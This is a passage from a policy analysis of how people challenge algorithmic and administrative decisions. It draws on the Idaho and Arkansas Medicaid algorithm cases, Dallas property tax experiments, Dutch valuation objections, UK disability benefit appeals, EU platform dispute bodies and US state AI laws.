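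The lawyers obtained the formula through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence. Richard Eppink of the ACLU described their findings in a 2017 interview with his colleague Jay Stanley, *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case*. The state based the formula on past spending records but threw out about two-thirds of them because of errors and entries that didn't make sense. Experts also found basic statistical flaws. In March 2016 the district court ruled that the budget tool was arbitrary and violated due process.

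An individual explanation would not have exposed these problems. If Idaho had told someone, "Your budget fell by $4,000 because you need less help with dressing," the explanation would have been true as long as the formula worked that way. The person might have disputed the claim about dressing, but they couldn't have learned from the explanation that the formula rested on a third of the records. Discovering that took access to the data and someone able to analyse it.

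The parties settled in 2017, and Idaho agreed to develop a new method for setting budgets. A formula would turn the results of a new needs assessment into a budget for each person. Idaho chose an assessment whose manual a private publisher controlled. In 2023 the court ruled that people whose budgets depended on the assessment had to be able to see the manual. Without it, someone who scored 2 on a question couldn't tell whether they should have scored 3.

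The ruling is a large part of why Idaho still had no replacement years after the settlement. The state couldn't finish a new formula until it had an assessment it could both use and disclose. Agencies could avoid this kind of delay if, before buying an assessment, they insisted on the right to disclose its scoring rules.

### Coding errors in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care it would give to older and disabled people on Medicaid. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgment. They still visited people and asked them questions, but software now used the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, published by The Verge in 2018, describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. Her care fell from 56 hours a week to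 32, and the nurse couldn't tell her why.

Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court. Lecher reports that only about 60 of the many answers affected the result, and that a difference of one point on a few questions could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. When the lawyers and witnesses examined the calculations, they found that the software didn't match the algorithm its designers had intended. The company that installed it had used a version that left out diabetes and had also miscoded cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, usually by reducing their hours.

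A person could hardly have found these mistakes from a statement of reasons. If the nurse had recorded cerebral palsy correctly, a copy of the answers would have looked fine. An explanation of the result would have listed the answers the software used, but the person would have had to notice that the diagnosis was missing and know that it should have counted. The reliable way to find such an error is to work through the intended formula by hand and compare the result with the computer's.

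The patients won because the state had not properly told the public that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment, not because of the coding errors. Arkansas law requires agencies to announce a proposed rule and let the public comment on it. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new system, and in May 2018 a trial judge struck down the rule that had introduced it.

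This ground helped the patients because they didn't need to prove that the algorithm had got each person's hours wrong. If the rule was invalid, the state couldn't apply it to anyone. But the court objected to how Arkansas had adopted the algorithm, so the state could try again after a proper announcement and comment period. Adopting the rule lawfully would not have corrected the code, and neither step would have settled whether 32 hours a week was enough for Dobbs.

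## Deadlines, costs and help in filing a challenge

Someone who finds a mistake in a notice still has to fill in a form, gather evidence, meet a deadline and accept any risk that comes with complaining. The best evidence on how much these demands deter people comes from property tax in Dallas County, Texas, where researchers made filing easier for some households and measured the effect.

### Letters to Dallas homeowners

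The county's appraisal district uses statistical models to estimate what each home is worth, and this estimate determines the owner's tax. Owners have a month to protest. Filing is free, a protest can't raise the tax, and an owner who misses the hearing loses only the protest. Yet only about 17 percent of owners protested in 2020, half of them through agents. About 70 percent of the protests that owners filed themselves succeeded, saving an average of $485 each in the first year.

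For *My Taxes are Too Darn High*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020) sent letters to 50,394 households, chosen at random from the 78,462 they had selected. Every letter repeated the district's valuation and pointed to a website with step-by-step filing instructions. Some letters also contained a ready-made argument, written as it would appear on the form. It gave the address and price of a similar home nearby that had sold for less than the recipient's valuation. These letters added that many protests never reach a hearing and that there is no penalty for missing a hearing.

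| Letter | Share who filed a protest themselves |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7% |
| Filing instructions | 10.5% |
| Filing instructions and a ready-made argument | 12.2% |

The instructions alone produced about half of the full letter's effect. Their effect was similar among households that had received the district's official notice a few days earlier, which suggests they did more than remind people. Those households already knew their valuation, so the help with the procedure probably mattered more than seeing the valuation again.

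The argument added another 1.7 percentage points. Some of that may be due to the reassurance about hearings, but many owners clearly used the argument. Among people who filed online and gave their own estimate of their home's value, the share who entered almost exactly the suggested figure was 15 percentage points higher than among those who got no letter. The fuller letter gave owners evidence against the district's valuation and words to put on the form, but neither letter explained how the district had reached that valuation.

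The additional protests that came from making filing easier succeeded almost as often as protests filed without help. About 75 percent of the additional protests from the full letter succeeded, compared with 78 percent of protests from households that got no letter. If the county sent this letter to 100,000 similar households, it could expect about 3,500 more protests to review and 2,600 more reductions. At $485 each, the reductions would cost the county about $1.3 million in tax in the first year.

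Nathan and colleagues also estimated the effort of filing in dollars. Texas limits how fast the taxable value of a main home can rise, so some owners save less than others from the same cut in their valuation. Filing fell by about 2.14 percentage points for every $100 less at stake. After adjusting for unopened letters, they found that the full letter raised filing by 4.98 points, as much as an extra $232 in savings would have (4.98 ÷ 2.14 × 100). The average protest, including failed ones, saved $338, so for many owners a free procedure with good odds may not have been worth the trouble. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people who respond to help are like those who respond to money.

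The study is better evidence about filing protests than about correcting errors. The value of a home that hasn't sold recently is uncertain, and the researchers deliberately looked for comparable homes that had sold for 5 to 20 percent less than the district's valuation. Some owners protested even though the district had valued their home below an independent estimate.

Information can also discourage filing. Half of the letters gave the county's average tax rate, and *Paying Your Fair Share*, by the same researchers, reports that people who believe others pay a higher rate are less likely to appeal. Raising people's estimate of the rate others paid by 0.1 percentage points reduced protests by 3.9 points. Yet the county average doesn't show whether the district has valued a person's own home correctly.

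### Time limits, fees and fear

Most Dallas owners file shortly before the deadline. With a shorter time limit, some of them would probably miss it, although others would file earlier. The Boston housing applicants, who had only ten days, would benefit more from an extension. A longer limit makes an institution wait longer before it can treat a decision as final. Accepting late challenges from people with a good excuse would burden it less.

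Dallas charges nothing, but Alaska makes owners pay to protest. If the Dallas estimate applies to fees, a $50 fee would reduce filing by about one percentage point, from a base of under 9 percent. The true effect could be larger, because the owner is certain to pay the fee but saves tax only if the protest succeeds. A fee pays for some of the review and discourages weak challenges, but it also stops people with strong cases over small sums. Refunding the fee to people who win would help those who can afford to pay it upfront.

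The available ways of filing affect who files. Owners filed about three quarters of their own protests online in 2020, but older owners were much more likely to file by post. An agency that accepted only online forms would save staff time, but some of these older owners would not file.

Fear is easy to reduce when the danger isn't real. The Dallas letters could truthfully say that missing a hearing carried no penalty, whereas Florida's old Medicaid notices falsely warned that anyone who lost would have to repay benefits. Distrust is harder to reduce by adding a sentence to a notice. In a survey experiment with Indiana homeowners, *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) found that perceived discrimination and a lack of information both contributed to minority owners' lower appeal rate.

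### Payment while an appeal is pending

A person who has just lost their income may be unable to wait for an appeal. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, welfare payments must continue until the hearing. The Supreme Court accepted that the state would probably never recover some of the money it paid to people who later lost their hearings.

The rule protects only people who already receive a benefit, so it doesn't help someone whose first application has failed. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court also allowed the government to stop Social Security disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. The Court noted that disability benefits didn't depend on poverty, that the decisions rested largely on medical records, and that people who won their appeals would get back pay. The two sides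 cited reversal rates from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of appealed ones, but the Court said such figures rarely measure fairness well. Congress later let many people keep their disability payments during the early stages of an appeal, though they may have to repay the money if they lose.

Continuing payments during an appeal costs an agency less than the total it pays out. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against losing $500 a month, each appeal takes three months, and 400 people win. The agency pays out $1.5 million during the appeals, but it owed $600,000 of that to the winners anyway. The cost is $900,000, minus whatever it recovers from those who lose. Deciding appeals twice as fast would halve this cost, so continued payment gives the agency a reason to decide quickly. The drawback is that people who expect to lose also gain by filing.

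### Offers of legal help

A letter or a guide still leaves people to argue their own case. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) tested whether an offer of representation helps people in appeals over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. The study randomly assigned offers among 207 people who had sought help from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a clinic run by law students under faculty supervision.

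The offers of legal help had no statistically significant effect on whether claimants won, and they delayed the decisions. *Iatrogenic Legal Assistance* (2011), a law blog post whose title uses the medical term for harm caused by treatment, concluded that the offers had hurt claimants. Some legal aid practitioners concluded only that programmes with too few lawyers should find out which clients need one most.

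A delay matters to someone waiting for money, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful gain in the chance of winning. J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States* reports that claimants across the state won 47 percent of the appeals they started. With a win rate near 50 percent, a trial of 207 people in two equal groups would need an effect of about 19 percentage points to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. People without an offer could also look for a lawyer elsewhere. If the offer changed whether someone had a representative in only half of the cases, representation itself would have to raise the chance of winning by about 39 points to be detected as reliably.

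Lawyers may also have been less necessary in this setting. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* describes the appeals as new mini-trials, so claimants could tell their story again without having to find a legal flaw in the first decision. The study also can't show whether free representation would get more people to file, because its participants had already sought help with an appeal.

The same researchers found a large benefit in a Massachusetts district court, where tenants facing eviction received either limited help or an offer of a lawyer to handle the whole case (*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, 2013). About two thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. A parallel trial in a specialised housing court found no clear difference. Lawyers may add less where judges are used to people who represent themselves, but the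 two programmes also differed in other ways.

### Dutch home valuations and no-win-no-fee firms

In the Netherlands, homeowners can get free help with challenging the valuation of their home. Municipalities use models to value homes every year for tax, and owners can consult a valuation report that lists the recorded features of their home. An owner who disagrees can object to the municipality and then go to court. The municipality must first show that its valuation is right, as *No cure no pay in WOZ en BPM serieus probleem* (2021) explains, so an owner can start a review with very little evidence.

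Firms made a business of objecting to home valuations on homeowners' behalf. *Kostenvergoeding volgens Bpb en de woz-beschikking* (2021), a study by COELO, a research centre on local government finance, found that homeowners often paid nothing, win or lose, because the municipality paid the firm when an objection succeeded. The interior minister, Bruins Slot (2022), confirmed to parliament that objections about homes had risen from 160,000 in 2015 to 204,000 in 2019. By 2023 there were 685,000.

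The firms' objections were weaker on average. For 2023, Waarderingskamer's *Landelijk onderzoek afhandeling (no-cure-no-pay-)bezwaren WOZ 2024* (2024), a study by the valuation regulator, found that municipalities upheld 21.3 percent of them, compared with 41.8 percent of other objections. The firms still won more than 52,000 objections in the 250 municipalities studied. More than half of these successes involved input errors about secondary features of the home, such as its condition. An owner could notice such errors in a detailed valuation report.

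The government argued that the payments rewarded firms for filing as much as possible. Its explanatory memorandum, the *Memorie van toelichting* (2023), put the payment for a successful objection with a hearing at €592, for at most two hours' work. It said firms could add standard arguments largely automatically and had a reason to hold back information until a case reached court, where a win paid €1,674.

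The *Wet herwaardering proceskostenvergoedingen WOZ en bpm* (2023) cut these payments to a quarter from January 2024, and to a tenth when a court awards costs without changing the decision. Municipalities must now pay the money into the owner's bank account, so the firm has to collect it from the client. At a success rate of 21.3 percent, average income per objection fell from about €126 to €32. In January 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the limits were neither discriminatory nor contrary to EU law, according to Waarderingskamer's *Aandachtspunten afhandeling bezwaar- en beroepsprocedures* (2025).

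The following figures come from Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026). Subtracting the firms' objections from the total gives the number of other objections, most of which owners file themselves.

| Year | Average rise in home values | Objections by firms | Other objections | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17.0% | 305,000 | 380,000 | 33.7% |
| 2024 | 2.8% | 188,000 | 167,000 | 33.8% |
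| 2025 | 5.4% | 154,000 | 132,000 | 30.2% |
| 2026 | 10.6% | 36,000 | 184,000 | Not yet known |

The new law can't explain most of the drop in 2024, because other objections fell by more than half and people who file for themselves had no such payment to lose. The much smaller rise in valuations is a likelier cause. The figures for 2026 are better evidence that the law worked, because the firms' objections fell by three quarters in a year when values rose twice as fast as the year before. The regulator also noticed that the firms had almost stopped advertising. Other objections rose by about 52,000, so some former clients may have filed on their own.

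Municipalities and courts have saved a lot of work. Payments for legal costs fell from €41 million in 2023 to €14.5 million in 2025, and court cases about homes fell from 23,600 to 10,400. No-win-no-fee cases had previously accounted for about a quarter of the tax courts' costs and made other taxpayers wait longer.

The share of homes whose valuations were changed after an objection also fell, from 2.6 percent in 2023 to 0.9 percent in 2025. The regulator treats the low figure as a sign that valuations are reliable, but fewer objections would lower it even if the valuations were no more reliable. The regulator also says that many municipalities now fix simple mistakes without a formal objection, which these figures would not include. Owners who rely on a phone call can lose their right to object if the deadline passes, the situation described in the title of *Het was een fijn gesprek maar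 uw bezwaar helaas te laat* (2025) ("It was a pleasant conversation, but unfortunately your objection is too late").

Under a further reform, municipalities will have to check a home's recorded features with the owner periodically, before they set its value. This could correct errors without the owner having to object.

### Appeals written with AI

Dutch firms had automated much of their filing before chatbots could write a convincing letter. AI now offers similar help to people who file for themselves. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) recruited 645 Dallas households for *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* and gave all of them a website with filing instructions and evidence for an appeal. Half, chosen at random, could also ask an AI chatbot questions, and 78 percent of that half did. The chatbot raised the share who appealed without an agent from 41.4 to 50.5 percent.

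The increase of 9.1 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 17 points. The chatbot was added to instructions and evidence like those in the earlier letters, so it must have provided something else. The researchers' analysis of the conversations suggests that it helped people judge the information and decide what to do with it. Supporters of a land value tax report in a summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* that people with the chatbot more often uploaded their own evidence.

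The researchers mailed 45,200 postcards to find participants, so those who took part were unusually keen. The chatbot seemed to help less-advantaged households less, though the estimates for these groups were imprecise. In a related survey, 40 percent of Texas homeowners who had appealed without an agent said they had used a general AI tool such as ChatGPT. Neither that survey nor the rise in filing shows that appeals written with AI are more likely to succeed.

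If many more people file, reviewers may have less time for each case. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 people, 10,000 of them wrongly. At first, 25 percent of those wrongly refused and 2 percent of the others file, which makes 2,500 valid challenges and 1,800 invalid ones. Then AI makes filing nearly free, and the shares rise to 50 and 20 percent. The agency now gets 5,000 valid challenges and 18,000 invalid ones, more than five times as many in total, so the same staff have less than a fifth of the time for each. If they now recognise only half of the valid challenges, they correct 2,500 errors, the same number they would have corrected before if they had recognised every valid challenge.

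This outcome isn't inevitable. The additional protests in Dallas in 2020 were almost as strong as the usual ones, and a good chatbot could tell people when they have no case. But the large number of complaints about credit reports shows that volume can also give an institution an excuse to ignore people. An agency could ask for evidence, such as a payslip or a photograph of a leaking roof, instead of a long argument. That would take an honest person little effort and make a polished letter less important, but people can also use AI to forge payslips and photographs, so staff would still have to check some of them.

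## Who reviews the decision, on what evidence and with what power

Suppose Aisha asks her bank to reconsider and encloses a letter from the car lender confirming that she has paid off the loan. If the employee who opens it is only allowed to check whether the system followed its rules, she will lose, because the recorded ratio of 43 percent is over the limit. If the employee can correct the file and rerun the application, she will get her mortgage.

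### What a reviewer needs

An internal review may be enough for Aisha, because the bank has no stake in whether she still owes money on a car, and such a review is usually quick and cheap. Yaojun, however, would be asking a hospital to admit that a model it relies on is wrong about him, and Kyle Behm's father wanted employers to give up a test they had chosen. An independent reviewer has less reason to defend the model or the test, but may know less about how it works and can overrule a policy only if the law allows it.

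Some reviewers only look for mistakes in how the organisation reached its decision, while others decide the case afresh. Yaojun would probably lose if the reviewer only looked for mistakes, because the model handled his diet as its designers intended. A reviewer who decided afresh could take his blood disorder into account.

Reviewers also need the file. If they see only a score and a reason code, they know less about Aisha's debts than she does. They need the authority to override the model's output, and the organisation has to carry out their decision. If they must also give reasons, the person can judge whether to take the case further, and a later reviewer can check their work.

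### How a human review becomes a formality

A reviewer who handles 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If agreeing with the model takes one click but overruling it requires a written justification and a manager's approval, many reviewers will learn to agree. Targets can have the same effect. In 2017 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions disclosed, in response to a freedom of information request, that it aimed to uphold 80 percent of its original decisions when claimants asked it to reconsider them. It later dropped the target.

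The rate at which reviewers agree with the model is hard to interpret on its own. If they change 2 percent of its decisions, the model may be very good or the reviewers may not be examining the cases. An organisation could find out by mixing in cases whose right answer it already knows, say 100 correct refusals and 100 wrong ones. Reviewers who reverse 70 of the wrong refusals and 5 of the correct ones are clearly examining the cases, but if they reverse only 3 of the wrong ones and 2 of the correct ones, their review has almost no effect.

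Some warning signs are easier to collect. An organisation could record how long each review takes, how often the reviewer opens the applicant's documents, and how much reversal rates vary between reviewers with similar cases. It could also track how often an outside body reverses decisions that its own reviewers upheld.

### Disability benefit appeals in Britain

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of disability. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), not automated systems, decide claims after an assessment by a health professional. PIP still allows a rare comparison between internal and independent review, because claimants must ask DWP to reconsider a decision before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. The tribunal, which usually includes a judge and a doctor, decides the case afresh, and DWP must carry out its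 decision.

DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions made from 2021 to 2025 through both stages. It separates initial decisions from award reviews, in which DWP checks whether someone who already gets the benefit should keep it.

| Stage | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Share of decisions that claimants asked DWP to reconsider | 20% | 12% |
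| Share of completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Share of completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Share of appeals in which DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Share of decisions overturned at a hearing | 65% | 80% |

The tribunal overturns about four times as large a share of the initial decisions it reviews as DWP changes on reconsideration, but it sees far fewer people. Reconsideration changed roughly 3 percent of all initial decisions (20 percent × 16 percent), and tribunal hearings overturned another 3 percent. DWP reversed about another 1.3 percent after the claimant had appealed but before the hearing.

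DWP made those late reversals after it had already reconsidered the same decisions without giving the claimants what they wanted. In award reviews, it changed the decision in the claimant's favour in almost half of the appeals. Some claimants will have sent new evidence with their appeal, but the prospect of defending a decision before a tribunal probably also made DWP review it more carefully.

The 65 percent covers only cases that reached a hearing, so a tribunal might not overturn the same share of everything DWP upholds. By the time a case reaches a hearing, DWP has fixed some of the obvious mistakes, which should lower the tribunal's rate. Many people with weak cases have given up, which should raise it, but some people with strong cases have given up too. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, found that DWP left 780,000 awards unchanged at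 reconsideration between 2013 and 2020, and that only 360,000 of those claimants appealed. If the other 420,000 had appealed and a quarter of them had won, tribunals would have changed another 105,000 awards. As with the Medicare denials, finding the true number would require checking a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed.

### Why the tribunal reaches a different answer

DWP records one main reason for each decision that a tribunal overturns. A minister gave Parliament the figures in an answer that Parallel Parliament republished as *Personal Independence Payment* (2024).

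| Main reason | 2014 | 2019 | 2023 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing oral evidence | 75% | 43% | 37% |
| Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 14% | 41% | 56% |
| Convincing new documents | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Other | 4% | 12% | 6% |

When the tribunal overturned DWP decisions in 2023, it was mostly because it drew a different conclusion from the same facts. A clearer letter to the claimant wouldn't have changed DWP's view of those facts. Most of the other decisions were overturned because of oral evidence, and few because of new written evidence. An explanation could help claimants give oral evidence, provided the reviewer is willing to listen. For example, someone who knows that DWP thinks they can cook unaided can describe what happens when they try.

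These categories are rough, because an appeal can succeed for several reasons and DWP records only one. A panel may also write that it relied on "the same facts" even if hearing the claimant describe them changed its mind.

The best evidence that listening to claimants matters comes from reviews by the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). In 2019 its staff began contacting claimants, where appropriate, to collect more evidence during reconsideration. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 percent in January to 39 percent in December. The reviewers still worked for DWP, so independence can't explain the rise. But DWP changed its approach for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the rise came from contacting claimants.

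The tribunal figures fit this account. Between 2019 and 2020, the number of decisions overturned mainly because of oral evidence fell from 26,200 to 11,800, while the number overturned on the same facts rose slightly. DWP may have been hearing the oral evidence before cases reached the tribunal. But the pandemic also moved hearings to the telephone in 2020, which could have changed what claimants said or how panels recorded it.

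The improvement didn't last. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award fell between mid-2021 and mid-2022 and was 26 percent in the three months to April 2026. The official statistics don't show how much of the fall is due to better first decisions and how much to less thorough reviews.

Reconsideration and appeal to the tribunal are both slow. A typical reconsideration for a new claim took 43 days in April 2026, down about five weeks from three months earlier. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister's written answer, 71,000 PIP reconsiderations were outstanding in October, about as many as claimants request in three months. Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years* reports that the tribunal queue almost quadrupled in four years. Claimants won 63 percent of PIP appeals in the third quarter of 2025.

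In November 2026 a government-commissioned review recommended replacing PIP (DWP, *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system*, 2026). The government has accepted a proposal to hold fewer award reviews for people whose conditions are unlikely to improve. Tribunals overturn 80 percent of the award review decisions they hear, so holding fewer reviews could prevent many mistakes without anyone having to appeal.

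### Appeals against social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives social media users more ways to challenge a decision than most borrowers have. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why, including which rule it applied and whether it used automated means. The user can complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. It is unclear how well regulators enforce that ban. A member of the European Parliament asked the European Commission how it enforces the ban in a January 2026 written question, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

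Users can also go to an independent dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, has the largest set of recent figures. The table compares its results with the totals the European Commission published in February 2026.

| Reviewer and type of case | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
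| Platforms' own reviews, since the right to complain began | 165 million | 30% |
| All out-of-court bodies, first half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre, removed posts | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre, suspended accounts | Under 150 | 35% |
| Appeals Centre, reported posts left online | Over 2,100 | 63% |

The Appeals Centre's overall rate was 59 percent, but most of those cases came from people who wanted someone else's post taken down. For people challenging a decision against themselves, the rates were 52 and 35 percent. The lower rate, for suspended accounts, is close to the platforms' own 30 percent but is based on very few cases.

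These figures don't show that independent reviewers are better at finding mistakes. Complaining to a platform can take a few seconds, so people may complain about anything, while those who find an outside body and fill in its form probably feel more strongly about their case. The two groups of cases also differ in platform, period and subject. A fair test would send the same random sample of removed posts to the platform's reviewers and to an outside body, without telling either what the other had decided.

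Internal review helped far more people than the Appeals Centre did. Platforms reversed about 50 million decisions, or 30 percent of 165 million, while the Appeals Centre overturned 1,714 in a year after looking at the content. No outside body could examine tens of millions of posts individually, so its value has to come partly from improving the platforms' own reviews.

### Winning without a remedy

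The Appeals Centre made another 7,378 decisions in the user's favour without reviewing the content, because the platform hadn't supplied it. When a platform doesn't respond within 30 days, the centre may find for the user by default. If these decisions counted as ordinary wins, users would have won 88 percent of all cases. But a default decision doesn't establish that the platform was wrong, and the platform doesn't have to comply with it.

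Suspended accounts show the problem most clearly. More than 5,000 eligible people asked the centre to review a suspension, but it received the relevant content in fewer than 150 of the cases it decided. Sometimes the platform said it couldn't find the post, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. These users were entitled to a statement of reasons and had access to an independent reviewer, but the reviewer had no evidence to assess.

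In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues compare the reports of five dispute settlement bodies. Some of these researchers work for one of the five, User Rights in Berlin, so they have an interest in showing that the system is useful. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases, but in only 72.1 percent of the cases it reviewed on their substance. When it needed to see restricted content, it based 66 percent of its decisions on the fact that information was missing, and nearly all of those decisions favored the user.

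Outcomes differed by platform. At TikTok, close to 90 percent of cases ended the way User Rights had recommended, including those in which User Rights agreed with the platform. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, about 13 percent did. Users got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and under 7 percent at Meta. All three companies have the same duties to explain their decisions and to engage with the outside body in good faith.

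The system can work when the platform cooperates. In December 2025 a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required. The Appeals Centre looked at the photo and recommended restoring it for adults, which Meta did in March 2026. Knowing the rule helped the photographer because it could be compared with the picture.

Platforms also sometimes concede as soon as an outside body contacts them, much as DWP does before a hearing. Eder and colleagues report that platforms conceded in this way in 35.8 percent of the cases User Rights completed. The rate was over half at one platform and about 2 percent at another.

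### Evidence access in 168 legal cases

Stewart tried to measure directly whether explanations or evidence matter more, using 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. In the 120 cases that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while people who did not obtain it succeeded in 1 of 11.

Full access meant seeing the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. Partial access meant seeing outputs or being able to infer a pattern from aggregate data. Stewart separately graded the organisation's explanation, with the top grade requiring specific factors and their weights, thresholds or contributions. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference:

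| Explanation | Successes with evidence access | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

These numbers add up to 108 cases with access and 13 without, or 121 in total instead of the 120 in the headline result. Correcting this would barely change the success rates, but the discrepancy means Stewart classified or counted some cases inconsistently.

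Stewart coded every case alone. When Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later, 47 received the same code for evidence access, which shows consistency but not that another researcher would have agreed. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Plaintiffs with specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so this rule creates part of the association between access and winning. Partial access accounts for 58 of the 109 resolved cases with access.

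Some of the classifications are doubtful. Stewart counts six lawsuits against online platforms as having had full access but failing because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what users post. One of the six is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023 on whether Twitter had aided terrorism, rather than on Section 230. The two sides hadn't yet exchanged any evidence, and the plaintiffs, relatives of a man killed in an attack, weren't challenging a decision about themselves.

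Success is also defined loosely here, to include any settlement of at least $50,000. A company may pay that much to avoid the cost of a trial, and a settlement needn't reverse the original decision.

Selection bias is the biggest problem, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, plaintiffs drop cases when the evidence disappoints them, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim looks strong. Access to evidence may therefore partly reflect how strong a case already was. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 were still undecided, so their overall success rate could end up anywhere from 4 percent, if all 17 fail, to 64 percent, if all succeed.

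The table shows little about explanations in general. Almost everyone with access to the evidence won, so a better explanation could hardly have improved their results. The four people with detailed explanations but no access all lost, but that would happen about 6 percent of the time even if each had an even chance of winning. Court cases also leave out anyone who spots a mistake in a letter and gets it corrected by phone.

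The 33 successes without any explanation suggest that people can win in court without one if they can get evidence another way, as the lawyers in Idaho did. In the four failures, a detailed explanation was not enough. These findings don't depend on the 93 and 9 percent success rates being accurate, but they also don't show how many more people would win if everyone had access.

### Which reviews people prefer

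In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision that varied in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They also thought a human review they could take part in was the fairest.

The experiment measured which reviews people preferred, so it can't show whether those reviews correct more mistakes. Participants said they found a review fair partly because it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome. Someone whose refusal was correct might therefore prefer a lenient reviewer to an accurate one. Participants also wanted the reviewer to understand their situation fully, which is closer to a preference for accuracy.

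PIP claimants in DWP research wanted similar things, including quicker decisions, clearer communication, a reconsideration form enclosed with the decision letter, and face-to-face reassessment where appropriate. The tribunal figures give some support to meeting claimants in person, since oral evidence was the main reason for more than a third of the reversals in 2023. But hearing people takes time, so an agency with a fixed budget may have to choose between a thorough review and a quick one.

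### State laws that combine explanation with review

Colorado's legislature went further than federal credit law in 2024 with Senate Bill 24-205. When a high-risk AI system is a substantial factor in a decision against someone, such as on a loan or a job, the organisation must state the principal reasons, let the person correct wrong personal data, and allow an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

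Those steps would suit Aisha well. But the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow time for changes, so the 2024 text is a better guide to how such a law might work than to what people in Colorado can demand in December 2026.

In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules for significant decisions that technology makes without meaningful human involvement. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply. People can ask how the system used their data to reach the result, and they can correct that data under a separate right in the state's privacy law. Businesses must normally let people opt out of such decisions, but they don't have to if they offer an appeal to a human who understands the system's output and has the authority to overturn the decision.

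Whether someone in California gets a human review can therefore depend on which option the business chooses. Aisha would gain little from the rules, because California exempts data covered by a federal financial privacy law, including much of the data in a mortgage application. Job applicants may also have no appeal, because a separate exception for hiring lets an employer refuse the opt-out without offering one if the system works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

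## When individual appeals succeed and the system carries on

If a reviewer corrects Aisha's file, she gets her mortgage. But if the bank's software also counted paid-off loans against 5,000 other applicants, their refusals stand until somebody looks for them. System-wide correction means repairing an error for everyone it affected, including people who never complained. In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, public bodies wronged tens of thousands of people in the same way, and years passed between the first complaints and a repair for everyone.

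### How Robodebt created debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, instead averaged earnings from tax records, so someone who earned $26,000 in half the year and nothing in the other half appeared to earn $1,000 every fortnight.

Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 (these rates are invented). During the 13 fortnights without work, this person correctly reported no income and received $6,500, so they owe nothing. But at an income of $1,000, the benefit would have been only 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total, and a 10 percent "recovery fee" raises the bill to $6,435.

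Averaging works only for people with steady incomes. According to an analysis of government records published on the blog Austaxpolicy, only about 5 percent of people with earnings on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over a whole year. Among those whose income varied, more than 90 percent had periods when it differed from their average by over $100 a fortnight.

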